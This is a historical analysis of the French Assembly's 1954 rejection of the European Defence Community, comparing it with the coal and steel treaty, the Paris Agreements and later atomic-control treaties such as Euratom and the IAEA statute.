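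The war in Indochina brought down Joseph Laniel's government. The Assembly defeated it by 324 to 269 after a debate on the war, and on 10 June a press report, *CRUCIAL VOTE IN FRANCE*, said newspapers thought only a miracle could save it. Pierre Mendès France replaced Laniel a week later with a promise to end the war. Amicale MRP's *L'ISOLEMENT PARLEMENTAIRE DU GROUPE MRP*, a history of the Christian Democratic group, puts his support at 419 votes out of 626, with 47 against. The Assembly had chosen him because of Indochina, but one result was that the MRP, the EDC's strongest supporters, were outside the government that would have to decide on the treaty.

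### Brussels

Mendès France had doubts about the treaty, and his Cabinet was divided over it. In August he went to Brussels to ask the other five governments for a version that both sides of the Cabinet could accept. His proposals would have let any member veto the Commissariat's important decisions for eight years, limited the integrated army to the forces stationed in Germany, and allowed France to leave if American and British troops withdrew from the continent. Three Gaullist ministers had already resigned because they thought even this draft gave away too much.

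The other governments refused the changes. Four of their parliaments had already approved the 1952 text, and changes this large would have required them to vote again. Putnam describes this problem with late amendments.

Diplomats at the French Foreign Ministry, known as the Quai d'Orsay, had drafted the compromise. *The Quai d'Orsay and the European defence community crisis of 1954* argues that they were particularly important in deciding the EDC's fate. Dwan goes further and describes a deliberate, managed rejection. Her account fits the fact that the Belgians and Germans were almost certain to refuse the draft. But the Prime Minister may also have asked for too much because he was seeking the only treaty he thought his Assembly would pass.

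Back in Paris, Mendès France put the original treaty before the Assembly without recommending it. He also refused to make the vote a question of confidence. A confidence vote would have forced deputies to choose between accepting the treaty and bringing down a popular government.

### The vote of 30 August

The debate opened on 28 August. Supporters of the treaty soon concluded that they would lose and proposed a *motion préjudicielle*, which would have suspended the debate and sent Mendès France back for another conference. Opponents replied with a *question préalable*, a motion that closes the debate and disposes of the bill. On 29 August both sides withdrew their motions so that more deputies could speak.

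The truce ended the next morning. The official record, Journal officiel de la République française's *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale du 30 août 1954* (1954), shows that Alfred Chupin, a supporter of the treaty, told the Assembly that he had co-signed the motion to suspend the debate, that nobody had consulted him before withdrawing it, and that he was reinstating it. Adolphe Aumeran, a conservative opponent, immediately reinstated the question préalable, which took precedence under the Assembly's rules. Mendès France and the chairman of the foreign affairs committee appealed to Chupin to withdraw his motion, but he refused, and this led to the vote that defeated the treaty.

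The rules allowed one speech for the motion and one against. The treaty's opponents chose Édouard Herriot, the Assembly's former president, who was 82 and too weak to climb to the rostrum. He spoke from his seat about Germany, Russia and Britain's failure to commit itself, and said the treaty would be the end of France.

Christian Pineau, a Socialist who had spent two years in a prison cell in Lyon and a deportation camp, replied to Herriot that the lesson he drew was to make sure such camps never came back. He did not defend the treaty in detail but worried about the alternative. He said he would feel much freer if he knew what policy would replace the EDC and whether the Assembly had a majority for it, "but I know nothing of it and nobody does". Deputies were comparing the treaty with an alternative that the government had not described, so those who feared a German army could hope that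 rejecting the treaty would prevent one.

The motion passed by 319 votes to 264, and the president of the Assembly declared the bill rejected. The Journal officiel de la République française clearly shows that the vote defeated the bill, although Deschamps and Mourlon-Druol both write that the Assembly postponed ratification. The same bill covered the agreements that were to end the occupation of West Germany, so the vote rejected those as well as the EDC. Paul Reynaud, a former Prime Minister, protested that no French parliament had ever rejected a treaty without hearing its author or the man who signed it. Neither Pleven nor Schuman had spoken, though both were members of the Assembly.

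Accounts differ on how many deputies abstained. The announced result gives 583 votes cast but no figure for abstentions. If the Assembly still had the 626 members it had at the June vote, about 43 deputies abstained or were absent. Mendès France and his ministers were among them, according to *FRANCE*, Time magazine's report on the vote.

| Group | Size of group | Votes against the treaty |
|---|---|---|
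| Communists | 99 | 99 |
| Gaullists | 73 | 67 |
| Socialists | 105 | 53 |
| Radicals (Mendès France's party) | 76 | 34 |
| UDSR (Pleven's party) | 24 | 10 |
| MRP | 88 voting | 2 |
| All others, mainly conservatives | not given | 54, by subtraction |

These press figures may be off by a vote or two, but they fit other reports. Press' *FINAL VOTE* (1954), a New Zealand newspaper article, reports that 50 Socialists followed party discipline and voted for the treaty, which leaves two of the 105 unaccounted for.

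If 28 deputies had changed sides, the motion would have failed by one vote. Just over half of the 53 Socialists who defied their party's instructions would have been enough. Time notes that American diplomats had expected a smaller revolt. The treaty would still have needed to win a later vote, and Mendès France's defenders, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that the majority against it would have grown to about 115 if the debate had continued to the end.

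When the president read out the result, a conservative deputy called out that today the Communist votes counted. Mendès France had refused in June to count them towards his own majority. Without the Communist votes, the treaty would have had 264 votes to 220.

The Communists' 99 votes also made a simple majority harder to win in this Assembly. No concession was going to win any of them, so the treaty's supporters needed 292 of the other 484 votes cast, or 60 per cent. Most Gaullists were nearly as firm. Excluding their 67 votes as well raises the required share to 70 per cent, slightly above the two-thirds that a treaty needs in the US Senate. The supporters won 63 per cent of the remaining votes.

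### Why the Assembly refused

Fear of Germany alone does not explain the French rejection well, though it is the oldest explanation and came up throughout the debate. The treaty's supporters had the same memories as its opponents. Schuman's party, which included former Resistance members, voted 86 to 2 for the treaty, and Pineau, another supporter, had been in the camps. Both sides wanted security against Germany but disagreed about whether a common army would provide it. Four months later, the Assembly also accepted German rearmament through NATO, with fewer restrictions on Germany than the EDC would have imposed.

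That later decision fits the argument about sovereignty much better. NATO did not require France to merge its army with anyone's, so a Gaullist who had voted against the EDC could support German rearmament in NATO without contradicting himself. The changes that Mendès France requested in Brussels also fit this argument, since they mostly concerned the Commissariat's power over governments. But the comparison is imperfect, because by December deputies had learned that their allies would rearm Germany whatever France did. Both the treaty and the consequences of rejecting it had changed.

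The fading Soviet threat probably lost the treaty some votes in France, but there is little sign that it ever had a safe majority there. Mourlon-Druol and Deschamps both give weight to the fading threat. Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July, and German soldiers seemed less urgent afterwards. But West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg faced the same Soviet Union and still approved the treaty. The Bundestag voted for it two weeks after Stalin's death, and Belgium and Luxembourg completed their approvals after the Korean armistice. In France, Pinay had not dared to hold a vote even in 1952, while the war was still going on. Dwan found in the archives that French policymakers had worried surprisingly little about the Soviet threat throughout.

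*France Defeats EDC* (1957), a collection edited by Raymond Aron and Daniel Lerner, emphasizes the crisis-ridden French political system. Aron called the quarrel the greatest ideological and political debate in France since the Dreyfus affair, which had divided the country half a century earlier over a Jewish officer's false conviction for treason. Party fragmentation explains the delay well, because every government between 1952 and 1954 depended on a coalition that included both supporters and opponents of the EDC and could have broken up over it. It explains the refusal less well. The same Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty within six months of its election in 1951, and the day after it refused the EDC, it backed Mendès France's foreign policy by 418 to 162.

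In *Showing Ideas as Causes* (2002), the political scientist Craig Parsons argues that French politicians' differing ideas of what Europe should be cut across party, economic interest and the left-right divide. Some wanted supranational institutions, some preferred looser cooperation between governments, and others trusted traditional alliances. If two Socialists with similar voters and the same party instructions voted differently on the EDC, neither interest nor party can easily account for the difference, which leaves their ideas. The Socialist vote of 53 to 50 is a strong example. On this view, it also mattered who held office. Schuman lost his post and Mendès France gained his largely for reasons unconnected with Europe, but the change replaced a believer in supranational institutions with a sceptic.

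An even split can have causes other than ideas. Socialists may have differed about Germany because of what happened to them in the war, or about Mendès France because some liked his economic programme. Attributing the remaining difference to ideas requires evidence of those ideas from outside the vote itself.

The voting records of individual deputies can help test these explanations. A deputy who objected to supranational authority should have voted against the coal and steel treaty and the EDC but could accept German rearmament through NATO. One who feared German soldiers could vote for the coal and steel treaty but should have opposed both military treaties. One who believed in a supranational Europe should have supported the coal and steel treaty and the EDC even when his party leaned the other way, and his speeches from before 1950 should reflect that belief. If party fragmentation was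 the cause, votes should show no such consistency, because deputies would have been responding to whichever coalition was in danger that month. The Communists should be excluded because they opposed all three treaties, which is consistent with more than one of these explanations.

Voting records are less useful for testing Dwan's explanation because it is mainly about the officials and ministers who prepared the decision. She argues that French policy was more consistent than it looks. In her account, France proposed the European army because it wanted to lead the Western alliance alongside the United States, and dropped it for the same reason once senior diplomats decided that the EDC would tie France down as one European member among six. This helps explain why no French government after the signing made a determined effort to get the treaty ratified, which the other explanations mostly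 leave out. It explains the deputies' votes less well. Half of the Socialists defied their party, and it seems unlikely that they did so for the Foreign Ministry. Dwan also describes the wider public as largely untouched by the parliamentary quarrel, while Mourlon-Druol describes it as deeply opposed to the European army.

Her account would be stronger if the papers showed that officials expected the Brussels conference to fail, or that they advised Mendès France against a vote of confidence because he might win. Pinay accused him of something similar on 31 August, saying that he had predicted the majority exactly but had left out the influence he could have had himself. Mendès France answered that Pinay's government had signed the treaty and that he could not recall Pinay ever trying to bring it to a vote.

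## How much authority is transferred: treaties the French parliament approved

The Assembly elected in June 1951 voted on three treaties that tied France closely to West Germany. It approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951 and rejected the EDC in August 1954. Four months later it approved the Paris Agreements, which let West Germany rearm inside NATO. All three needed the same simple majority from largely the same deputies, so their designs are easier to compare than those of treaties voted on in different countries. The coal and steel treaty was supranational but created no army. The Paris Agreements allowed a German army but left most decisions to governments. The EDC combined a German military contribution with supranational control.

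### Supranational authority over coal and steel

Robert Schuman proposed the European Coal and Steel Community in May 1950. He said it would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible", according to a Brussels Times article on the treaty's 75th anniversary. Armies depended on steel, so the scheme had a security purpose even though it involved no soldiers.

A nine-member High Authority ran the Community. It took no instructions from governments, decided by majority, and could bind companies directly. It could tax coal and steel output at up to 1 per cent of its value without asking the member states, fine companies that broke the pricing rules, and forbid cartels and mergers. For drastic measures, such as production quotas in a slump, it needed the assent of a Council of ministers, where the other members could outvote France. Within its own field, the High Authority arguably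 had more power than the EDC treaty gave the Commissariat, which faced more national vetoes.

The government tabled the bill to ratify the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) treaty on 21 August 1951, and the Assembly passed it on 13 December by 377 votes to 232, according to CVCE's *La ratification du traité instituant la CECA en France*. CVCE's *Ratification of the ECSC Treaty* (1997) gives 233 votes against and describes the opposition the government faced. The Communists opposed any European community, and the Gaullists disliked the High Authority's supranational character. The government had to call two votes of confidence during the debates, and deputies amended the bill to ask for continued investment in French mines and steelworks and for a canal on the Moselle. In the upper house, conservatives joined the Gaullists and Communists and nearly stopped the treaty, until the government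 made promises about the supply of coke to French steelmakers. The treaty then passed by 182 to 32.

These concessions worked much like Putnam's side payments, and they were fairly easy to devise because a government can promise coke supplies to a politician who is worried about them. An equivalent is harder to find for a deputy who objects to French soldiers serving under a European commissioner.

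The result still surprised people. In *France and Europe*, Gillie (1951) called it "an astonishing act of self-recovery" by an Assembly that had spent much of its first four months quarrelling about school scholarships.

### A German army without a European one

Nine governments negotiated a replacement for the EDC in London and Paris and signed it on 23 October 1954, less than eight weeks after the EDC's defeat in the French parliament. These Paris Agreements ended the occupation of West Germany and admitted it to NATO. They also brought West Germany and Italy into a 1948 alliance of Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which became the Western European Union (WEU).

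Ifop (2018), the French polling institute, writes that these agreements involved no supranational integration, which is nearly right. The WEU Council decided by unanimity unless the text provided otherwise, according to NATO's *Documents relating to the revision and extension of the Brussels Treaty*. But two-thirds of the Council could relax some of the limits on German arms production, and if France began producing atomic weapons on the continent, a majority of the Council could decide how large a stock it could keep there. The agreements no longer provided for a common body to recruit, pay or organise French troops.

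The planned size of the German army hardly changed from the EDC treaty. The protocol on forces took its peacetime ceilings, including Germany's 12 divisions, from a special agreement annexed to that treaty. Any increase needed the consent of every member, so France could veto a larger German army. Mendès France told the Assembly on 23 December that "on the strictly military plane" the differences between the two treaties were insignificant (quoted in *Paris from EDC to WEU*, 1957).

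The political differences were large. The 12 divisions would now belong to a German national army, and West Germany would have its own seat in NATO. West Germany accepted some restrictions that applied to no other member, including a promise not to manufacture atomic weapons. Even so, Mourlon-Druol finds it ironic that the French refusal gave Germany much more than the EDC would have.

The agreements also partly met two old French demands, one concerning the Saar and the other for a British military commitment. A Franco-German accord provided for the Saar's "Europeanization", with a referendum in 1955, as the US State Department's Office of the Historian notes. Britain undertook to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of WEU's seven members. Bohy (1954), in *Avis sur les accords de Paris*, a draft resolution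 for the Council of Europe's assembly, welcomed this as an undertaking "of a nature never before given by the United Kingdom".

The British promise did not apply in "an acute overseas emergency", and Britain could ask NATO to review the terms if the troops put too great a strain on its external finances. Britain could also withdraw with the agreement of the three Benelux countries alone, since the four made a majority. French deputies hardly mentioned these limits, according to *Paris from EDC to WEU*. In 1958 Britain cut its army in Germany to 55,000 with the WEU Council's agreement, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1981).

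### The December votes

The Assembly had given the plan preliminary approval in October, and The Charlotte News (1954) reported that Mendès France was so sure of winning that he did not ask for a vote of confidence. He was less sure in private, and sounded discouraged when he telephoned the American ambassador, Douglas Dillon, just after midnight on 23 December. According to *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* (1954), Mendès France already expected to need a confidence vote to keep dangerous amendments out of the ratification law, and was unsure only about when to hold it.

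Maurice Faure, who intended to vote for the treaty, proposed one of those amendments. It would have suspended the agreements until the United States agreed to deliver its military aid through WEU's arms agency. Under the EDC, the Americans would have given the aid to the Commissariat, because the troops would also have belonged to it. Dillon replied that Congress would never let a foreign organisation distribute American weapons to national armies. Faure's amendment would have restored a little of the supranational authority that other deputies were glad the new treaty left out.

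In the early hours of 24 December, the Assembly approved the end of the occupation and the Saar accord but rejected German entry into WEU by 280 votes to 259. The MRP had planned to abstain but decided at the last minute to vote against it.

Mendès France now staked his government on the outcome. On 27 December he won a vote of confidence on German entry into NATO by 289 to 251. Some deputies then argued that France had done enough to satisfy its allies and could safely refuse the rest. "This is a package deal," he told them, according to Time's *France Reluctant Yes*. Opponents claimed that each change to the bill made it a new bill, which needed a new question of confidence and another 24 hours' delay. Léon Noël, a Gaullist, withdrew an amendment, which changed the bill, and then refused to get out of bed to reinstate it. On 30 December the Assembly reversed its earlier vote and approved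 WEU by 287 to 260.

About 80 of the 627 deputies did not vote, and some of these abstentions were deliberate. The moderates, a group of 115, chose which members would move from no to abstention and which from abstention to yes, so that no deputy would be the only one in his area to vote for German rearmament. Schuman, who supported the agreements, and his party colleague Georges Bidault, who opposed them, agreed to both abstain. The vote totals probably understate how many deputies were willing to see the agreements pass if others voted for them.

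The upper house still had to approve the agreements. France deposited its ratification on 5 May 1955, the day before the protocol on forces took effect, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol No. II on Forces of Western European Union*.

### Comparing the votes

| Vote in the Assembly | Common executive over the armed forces or industry | German troops | For | Against | Share in favour | Government staked on it |
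|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, December 1951 | Yes | No | 377 | 232 | 62% | Yes |
| EDC, 30 August 1954 | Yes | Yes | 264 | 319 | 45% | No |
| German entry into WEU, 24 December 1954 | No | Yes | 259 | 280 | 48% | No |
| German entry into WEU, 30 December 1954 | No | Yes | 287 | 260 | 52% | Yes |

Fear of German arms cannot fully explain why the Assembly rejected the EDC in August, because it later approved the Paris Agreements, which gave Germany as many divisions and far more control over them. A general dislike of supranational authority cannot fully explain it either, because the same Assembly had accepted the High Authority by a wide margin. The obvious conclusion is that deputies objected to supranational authority over the army in particular.

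The same figures could also mean that German rearmament and supranational authority each lost votes wherever they appeared. The EDC involved both, whereas the coal and steel treaty involved only supranational authority and passed with 145 votes to spare. On this reading armies are not a special case, and one parliamentary vote of each kind is too few to rule this out. But *Paris from EDC to WEU* gives a reason to think that the army did count for more. It argues that none of France's earlier commitments, including the coal and steel plan, was going to reduce its sovereignty substantially or remove it from the West's "big three". An army was closer to what deputies thought made France a great power.

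Some of the objection may have been to the wording. The same article speculates that many would have found the EDC treaty less unacceptable if it had used the phrase "association of European armies", with the French army among them, even with its provisions unchanged. But that phrase would also have implied a German army, and might have lost as many Socialist supporters as it gained Gaullist ones.

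The best evidence that design mattered is which deputies changed sides. The MRP, the party keenest on a supranational Europe, cast 86 votes for the EDC in August. According to Dillon's telegram of 31 December, it cast only 16 on 30 December for the Paris Agreements, which did not create a European army. Support from the other parties rose from 178 votes to 271, as deputies who had refused a European army more than made up for the votes the MRP withheld.

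The Socialists also divided differently. In August, 53 of them defied their party and voted against the EDC. After the December debate, the party punished 17 who had voted against the agreements every time. Those 17 evidently opposed German soldiers under any arrangement. If all of them had also voted against the EDC, the other 36 August rebels stopped opposing consistently once the plan for a common army was dropped, though party discipline and events abroad may have influenced some of them.

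The MRP figures also need to be read with some care, because the party detested Mendès France. Its deputies called the EDC's defeat "the crime of 30 August" and held him responsible. The Spectator (1954) described Bidault as voting against his own long-standing policies out of personal antagonism to Mendès France.

### What else had changed since August

The vote of 24 December suggests that the new design was not enough on its own. Without a question of confidence, German entry into WEU lost, with five fewer votes than the EDC had received. It passed six days later, although the treaty had not changed. The agreements probably had more support than the first vote indicates, since deputies could protest in the expectation of a second vote, and the treaty would probably have passed that night if the MRP had abstained as planned. Still, pressure between the two votes seems to have produced the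 final majority.

Much of the pressure came from the British government, which said in effect on 24 December that Germany would be armed whether France agreed or not. Hagerty (1954), in *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary (Hagerty)*, records that Churchill wanted Eisenhower to join him in a declaration and that Eisenhower refused. In the American statement, Eisenhower said only that he could not believe this was the final French decision. Mendès France wanted his allies to press the deputies over the weekend, but he warned that a joint declaration in the British tone would do more harm than good.

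He used the threat himself in the debate, saying that if France rejected the agreements, it would practically have left the Atlantic alliance and would have no seat at any conference with the Soviet Union. In August, Pineau had complained that nobody knew what would follow a refusal. By December, the deputies had been told that a refusal would leave Germany rearmed and France isolated.

The allies were less ready to carry this out than they sounded. On 29 December Dulles discussed a possible French refusal with the British ambassador, as Lyon recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of German Affairs* (1954). Dulles was considering an amendment that would let the WEU treaty take effect with six ratifications instead of seven. He had also asked whether Washington and London could restore German sovereignty without French consent, but his legal adviser found no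 sound legal basis for it. The two governments had been studying ways around a French refusal since June, before the EDC vote, so the main change by December was in what French deputies believed their allies would do.

American money may also have mattered. On 3 January 1955 Dulles and the Secretary of Defense agreed to "take off all holds" on military aid to France and procurement there, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The American promise to keep troops in Europe probably explains less of the difference between the votes, because Dulles had already given an assurance in connection with the EDC and in December proposed adapting its wording to the Paris Agreements.

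The effect of the British commitment is harder to separate from that of the treaty's design. Some deputies who opposed the EDC might have accepted it if Britain had also committed four divisions. But Britain had refused to join a supranational army and was willing to become a full member of WEU, so any votes gained by the British commitment were partly an effect of WEU's looser design.

Leadership also fits the results as well as the difference in authority does, since the government staked its survival on both treaties that passed but never on the EDC. If Mendès France had fought for the EDC as he fought for the Paris Agreements over ten days in December, he might have found the 28 deputies he needed. But his Cabinet was divided over the common army, so the treaty's design may partly explain the weak leadership.

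## Who is bound: the control of atomic materials

The EDC and the Paris Agreements also differed in whose atomic activities they restricted. The EDC treaty, which French deputies rejected, required a licence from the Commissariat for atomic material in all six countries, including France. Under the Paris Agreements, which the deputies accepted, only West Germany gave up making atomic weapons.

Later votes look similar. Legislatures approved Euratom, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, none of which restricted the weapons of the state whose vote mattered most. This suggests that a treaty imposing binding control of a dangerous technology can be ratified if it exempts the powerful member, meaning a state whose own capabilities the treaty would otherwise limit and without which it would achieve little. The record mostly fits this, but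 several of the votes depended partly on other things.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect complying states through inspections. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. A group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, wrote the American plan with much help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

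The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would not work, because a state with its own mines and plants could turn them to weapons whenever it liked. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. This would also make violations easier to detect. If only the authority could lawfully operate an enrichment plant, an inspector who found a national one would not need to work out what it was for.

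Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June 1946, added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. This would have removed the protection that makes the Security Council an intergovernmental body for the great powers. Acheson thought the addition unnecessary because he expected other states to respond to a seizure of atomic plants whatever the voting rules were.

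The plan would eventually have bound every state, but in stages. The authority would first survey raw materials and take control of them, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit surveyors and forgo a bomb while the United States kept several, and the plan set no date for the United States to give them up. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

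In December 1946 the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews what 43 works on AI governance have taken from this history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, blames Cold War tensions, sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. The broader explanation seems safer, because Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused even a plan with a fairer order of steps.

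In December 1945, before the Secretary of State left for talks in Moscow, a group of American senators protested that he might offer atomic information before any inspection existed. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then barred exchanges of information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Truman had chosen Baruch partly because senators trusted him, a choice that a negotiator in Putnam's two-level game might also make.

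No treaty based on the Baruch Plan reached the Senate. The Senate then had 96 members, so 33 could have blocked one, but nobody knows whether that many would have. The plan is therefore evidence about what rival governments will agree to, and only indirectly about ratification.

### Five hundred grams

Article 107 of the EDC treaty began by barring anyone in the six countries from producing, importing or exporting war materials, building prototypes of them or doing technical research on them without a licence from the Commissariat. The list of materials ran from machine guns to warships and included atomic weapons. The U.S. Senate's translation leaves out the annex that defined those weapons, because no English version was ready for the printer.

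The French text of that annex shows why the clause mattered to France. Its definition of an atomic weapon included any substance specially designed for one or essential to one, and nuclear fuel fell into that category once production exceeded 500 grams in a year. "Nuclear fuel" covered plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235, including the uranium-235 in uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent. The annex did not specify whether the 500-gram threshold applied to a plant, a company or a country.

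The annex excluded anything used in civilian industry or research from its definitions of chemical and biological weapons, but not from its definition of atomic weapons. A power station producing more than half a kilogram of plutonium a year would therefore have needed a licence. The Commissariat had to license civilian production, but it also had to check that the operator kept to civilian uses.

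The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which would take twelve years to accumulate at the EDC figure of 500 grams a year. France planned to produce plutonium much faster. Félix Gaillard, then a junior minister, presented its first five-year atomic plan in 1952, according to a chronology from the country's atomic energy commission, the CEA (2025). The plan led to three reactors at Marcoule in southern France, and the first could make 10 kilograms a year, twenty times the EDC figure, according to *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*, an article on the military history site Theatrum Belli.

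Strictly, 500 grams was the amount above which France needed a licence, though Theatrum Belli also describes it as a limit on French production. The Commissariat would have issued the licence, and the other members could outvote the French there. The Court could fine an unlicensed producer up to fifty times the value of the goods, and the Commissariat could send its own agents into factories. The treaty was to last fifty years, and any amendment needed ratification by all six states.

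The rules were harsher for Germany, although the treaty officially ruled out discrimination. In "strategically exposed areas", the Commissariat could license atomic weapons only if the Council agreed unanimously. On the day the treaty was signed, Adenauer wrote to the other governments that West Germany lay in such an area and would not regard a refusal as discrimination. Any member could therefore have vetoed a German bomb, but France would have had no veto over the commissioners' decision on a French one.

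France might have used another exception. The Commissariat had to grant general licences for equipment needed by national forces outside the European army, and France would have kept such forces for its empire. But the Commissariat also had to make sure that these forces did not use the licences beyond their needs, so France would have had to persuade the commissioners that its colonial army needed atomic bombs.

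Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA from 1951, fought the 500-gram rule. Army officers who wanted a French bomb had the same reason to object. The CEA was also considering expansion. On 16 July 1954, six weeks before the Assembly's vote, one of its directors set out proposals for a second five-year plan (Guéron, 1954, in *Note interne du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique sur la politique nucléaire française*).

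It is much harder to show that the clause changed votes in the Assembly. France had no announced weapons programme for deputies to defend. The 99 Communists, nearly a third of the majority against the treaty, opposed atomic weapons and had tried in 1952 to write a ban on them into the five-year plan. Neither the themes of Herriot's speech nor the reasons Mourlon-Druol gives for the refusal concerned plutonium. The atomic clause could have decided the result only if it accounted for the votes of at least 28 of the 220 non-Communist opponents, about one in eight.

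The clause more plausibly affected the result through ministers and the officials who, in Dwan's account, cared above all about France's place in the Western alliance. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, five months after France signed the treaty. From then on, needing a European licence for plutonium would have made France look less like the equal of Britain and the United States. But this is an inference from those officials' general aims, and Dwan does not make the atomic clause central to her argument.

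Mendès France's behaviour also fits it. The CEA dates the start of the French decision to build atomic weapons to his government in 1954, when it created a study office with the deliberately bland name of Bureau d'Études Générales. He held the main ministerial meeting on the subject on 26 December, between the two votes on German entry into WEU. Historians disagree about whether he decided to build a bomb that day. He evidently wanted to keep the option open four months after the EDC's defeat, though that does not prove he was thinking of it in August.

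### Germany's promise

Adenauer's new offer at the London conference in October 1954 was that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. The Paris Agreements put this promise into a protocol on arms control, and another protocol set up an agency to check it (both are in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*). The negotiators reused most of the EDC's definition of an atomic weapon but dropped the 500-gram rule.

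The new agency would inspect German industry to confirm that it was not making the forbidden weapons. France had accepted only the WEU Council's say over its atomic stock, and even this had little effect. France tested a bomb in 1960 and never let the agency inspect its atomic weapons.

The change removed the French atomic officials' objection, but the plan for a European army was dropped at the same time. Because both were gone by the December votes, we cannot tell from those votes how much each had contributed to the EDC's defeat in August.

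West Germany had to ratify the agreements too, and the Bundestag approved them in February 1955. The Social Democrats voted against them, mainly because they feared the agreements would endanger German reunification. The promise covered only manufacture on German soil and did not mention owning weapons or helping to make them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 the French, German and Italian defence ministers discussed producing atomic weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks.

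### Euratom

After the EDC's defeat, Jean Monnet promoted a European atomic energy community, Euratom, to restart European integration. Like the EDC, it threatened to bind France, because Monnet's supporters wanted the members to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The CEA's leaders feared having to share their technical lead with the other members, and Guillaumat thought the military programme should come first. Some French officers opposed the plan because nuclear energy has both civilian and military uses, as CVCE's *Euratom and France's military plans* points out.

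Guy Mollet, a Socialist, became Prime Minister in early 1956 and at first favoured a purely peaceful Euratom. By July he was assuring the Assembly that Euratom would not stop France from making atomic weapons, and offered only to delay any test until 1961. The Assembly voted 332 to 181 to let the negotiations proceed. Germany still wanted equal rules for all members, but the French government said it would accept a purely civilian commitment only as part of worldwide nuclear disarmament. According to CVCE, Adenauer gave way in January 1957 because he wanted the Common Market, which the six governments were negotiating at the same time. Euratom's inspectors would have no access to French military plants.

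The defence committee of the French upper house examined the Euratom treaty in July 1957. Its rapporteur, General Antoine Béthouart, wrote in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission de la défense nationale* (1957) that the committee had disliked the original proposal because it would have barred all military use. The Suez crisis of late 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon an attack on Egypt, had hardened this view. He wrote that France could count only on itself in some regions, and that joining a Euratom that denied it the most effective weapons was now out of the question.

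Béthouart then tested the text against three conditions. France needed a legal right to use fissile material for weapons, enough material to make them, and secrecy.

The legal right came indirectly from Article 52, which barred Euratom's supply agency from discriminating between buyers by intended use unless that use was "illicit". Béthouart argued that whether a use was illicit depended on what the state had promised elsewhere. France had made no promise about atomic weapons, so every use was lawful for it. By the same reasoning, Germany's 1954 promise made a German bomb illicit, even though the article named no country.

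Supply was less certain, because Euratom would own all special fissile material in the six countries and give members equal access to it. France was the only member with a large plutonium programme and had plenty of uranium, so equal access could only reduce its share. One clause gave existing projects priority for ten years, and another, Article 62, let producers keep material for their own programmes, but Béthouart found Article 62 unclear. He relied instead on Maurice Faure, the junior foreign minister, who had assured the committee in February that national needs would have priority "ad vitam aeternam" (forever). To keep that priority, France would only have to report a programme to the agency, and it would always have one to report.

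On secrecy, the committee could point to Article 84. Safeguards (the inspection and accounting that check whether material goes to weapons) would not apply to material that a state was processing for defence or had stored at a military site. Béthouart said that all control stopped at the gates of the arsenals. The other members would still learn how much material France sent to its arsenals, and could roughly estimate how many bombs it had. He did not think this mattered much, since intelligence services could work it out anyway.

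He also liked that the treaty constrained other countries. Without it, he wrote, the United States might make a private atomic agreement with some great industrial power in Europe, which could then dominate the continent's energy. He didn't name the country, but few of his readers can have doubted which one he meant. Under Euratom, such agreements would need the community's approval. The committee recommended ratification on condition that ministers repeated their assurances in open session.

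This is better evidence of an exemption's effect than the EDC vote, because legislators stated the condition themselves before they voted. The Assembly's final vote for Euratom in July 1957, by 342 to 239, is less informative because the same bill covered the Common Market, which affected far more voters, and because the 1956 elections had nearly wiped out the Gaullists. The committee's opinion makes it likely that a Euratom without Article 84 would have met serious resistance in France, though it cannot show that the treaty would have failed.

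### Two treaties in the US Senate

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It became the IAEA, the model for proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The agency's statute gave it inspectors, but they could inspect only projects that received the agency's help or activities that a state asked them to inspect. A country that wanted a reactor through the agency would have to let them in. The United States expected to supply such help and never to need it, so it could join without opening any of its own plants to inspection.

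The Senate approved the statute in June 1957 by 67 votes to 19, nine more than the 58 needed. Critics objected less to inspection than to helping other countries, some of them communist, acquire atomic knowledge and material.

The Senate did worry about the statute's supranational amendment rule, under which an amendment takes effect for every member once two-thirds accept it. Senators approved the statute on the understanding that any amendment would come back to them, and that the United States would leave the agency if one took effect after they had refused it. They wanted this protection against future decisions made without them even though the agency's ordinary powers barely touched American plants.

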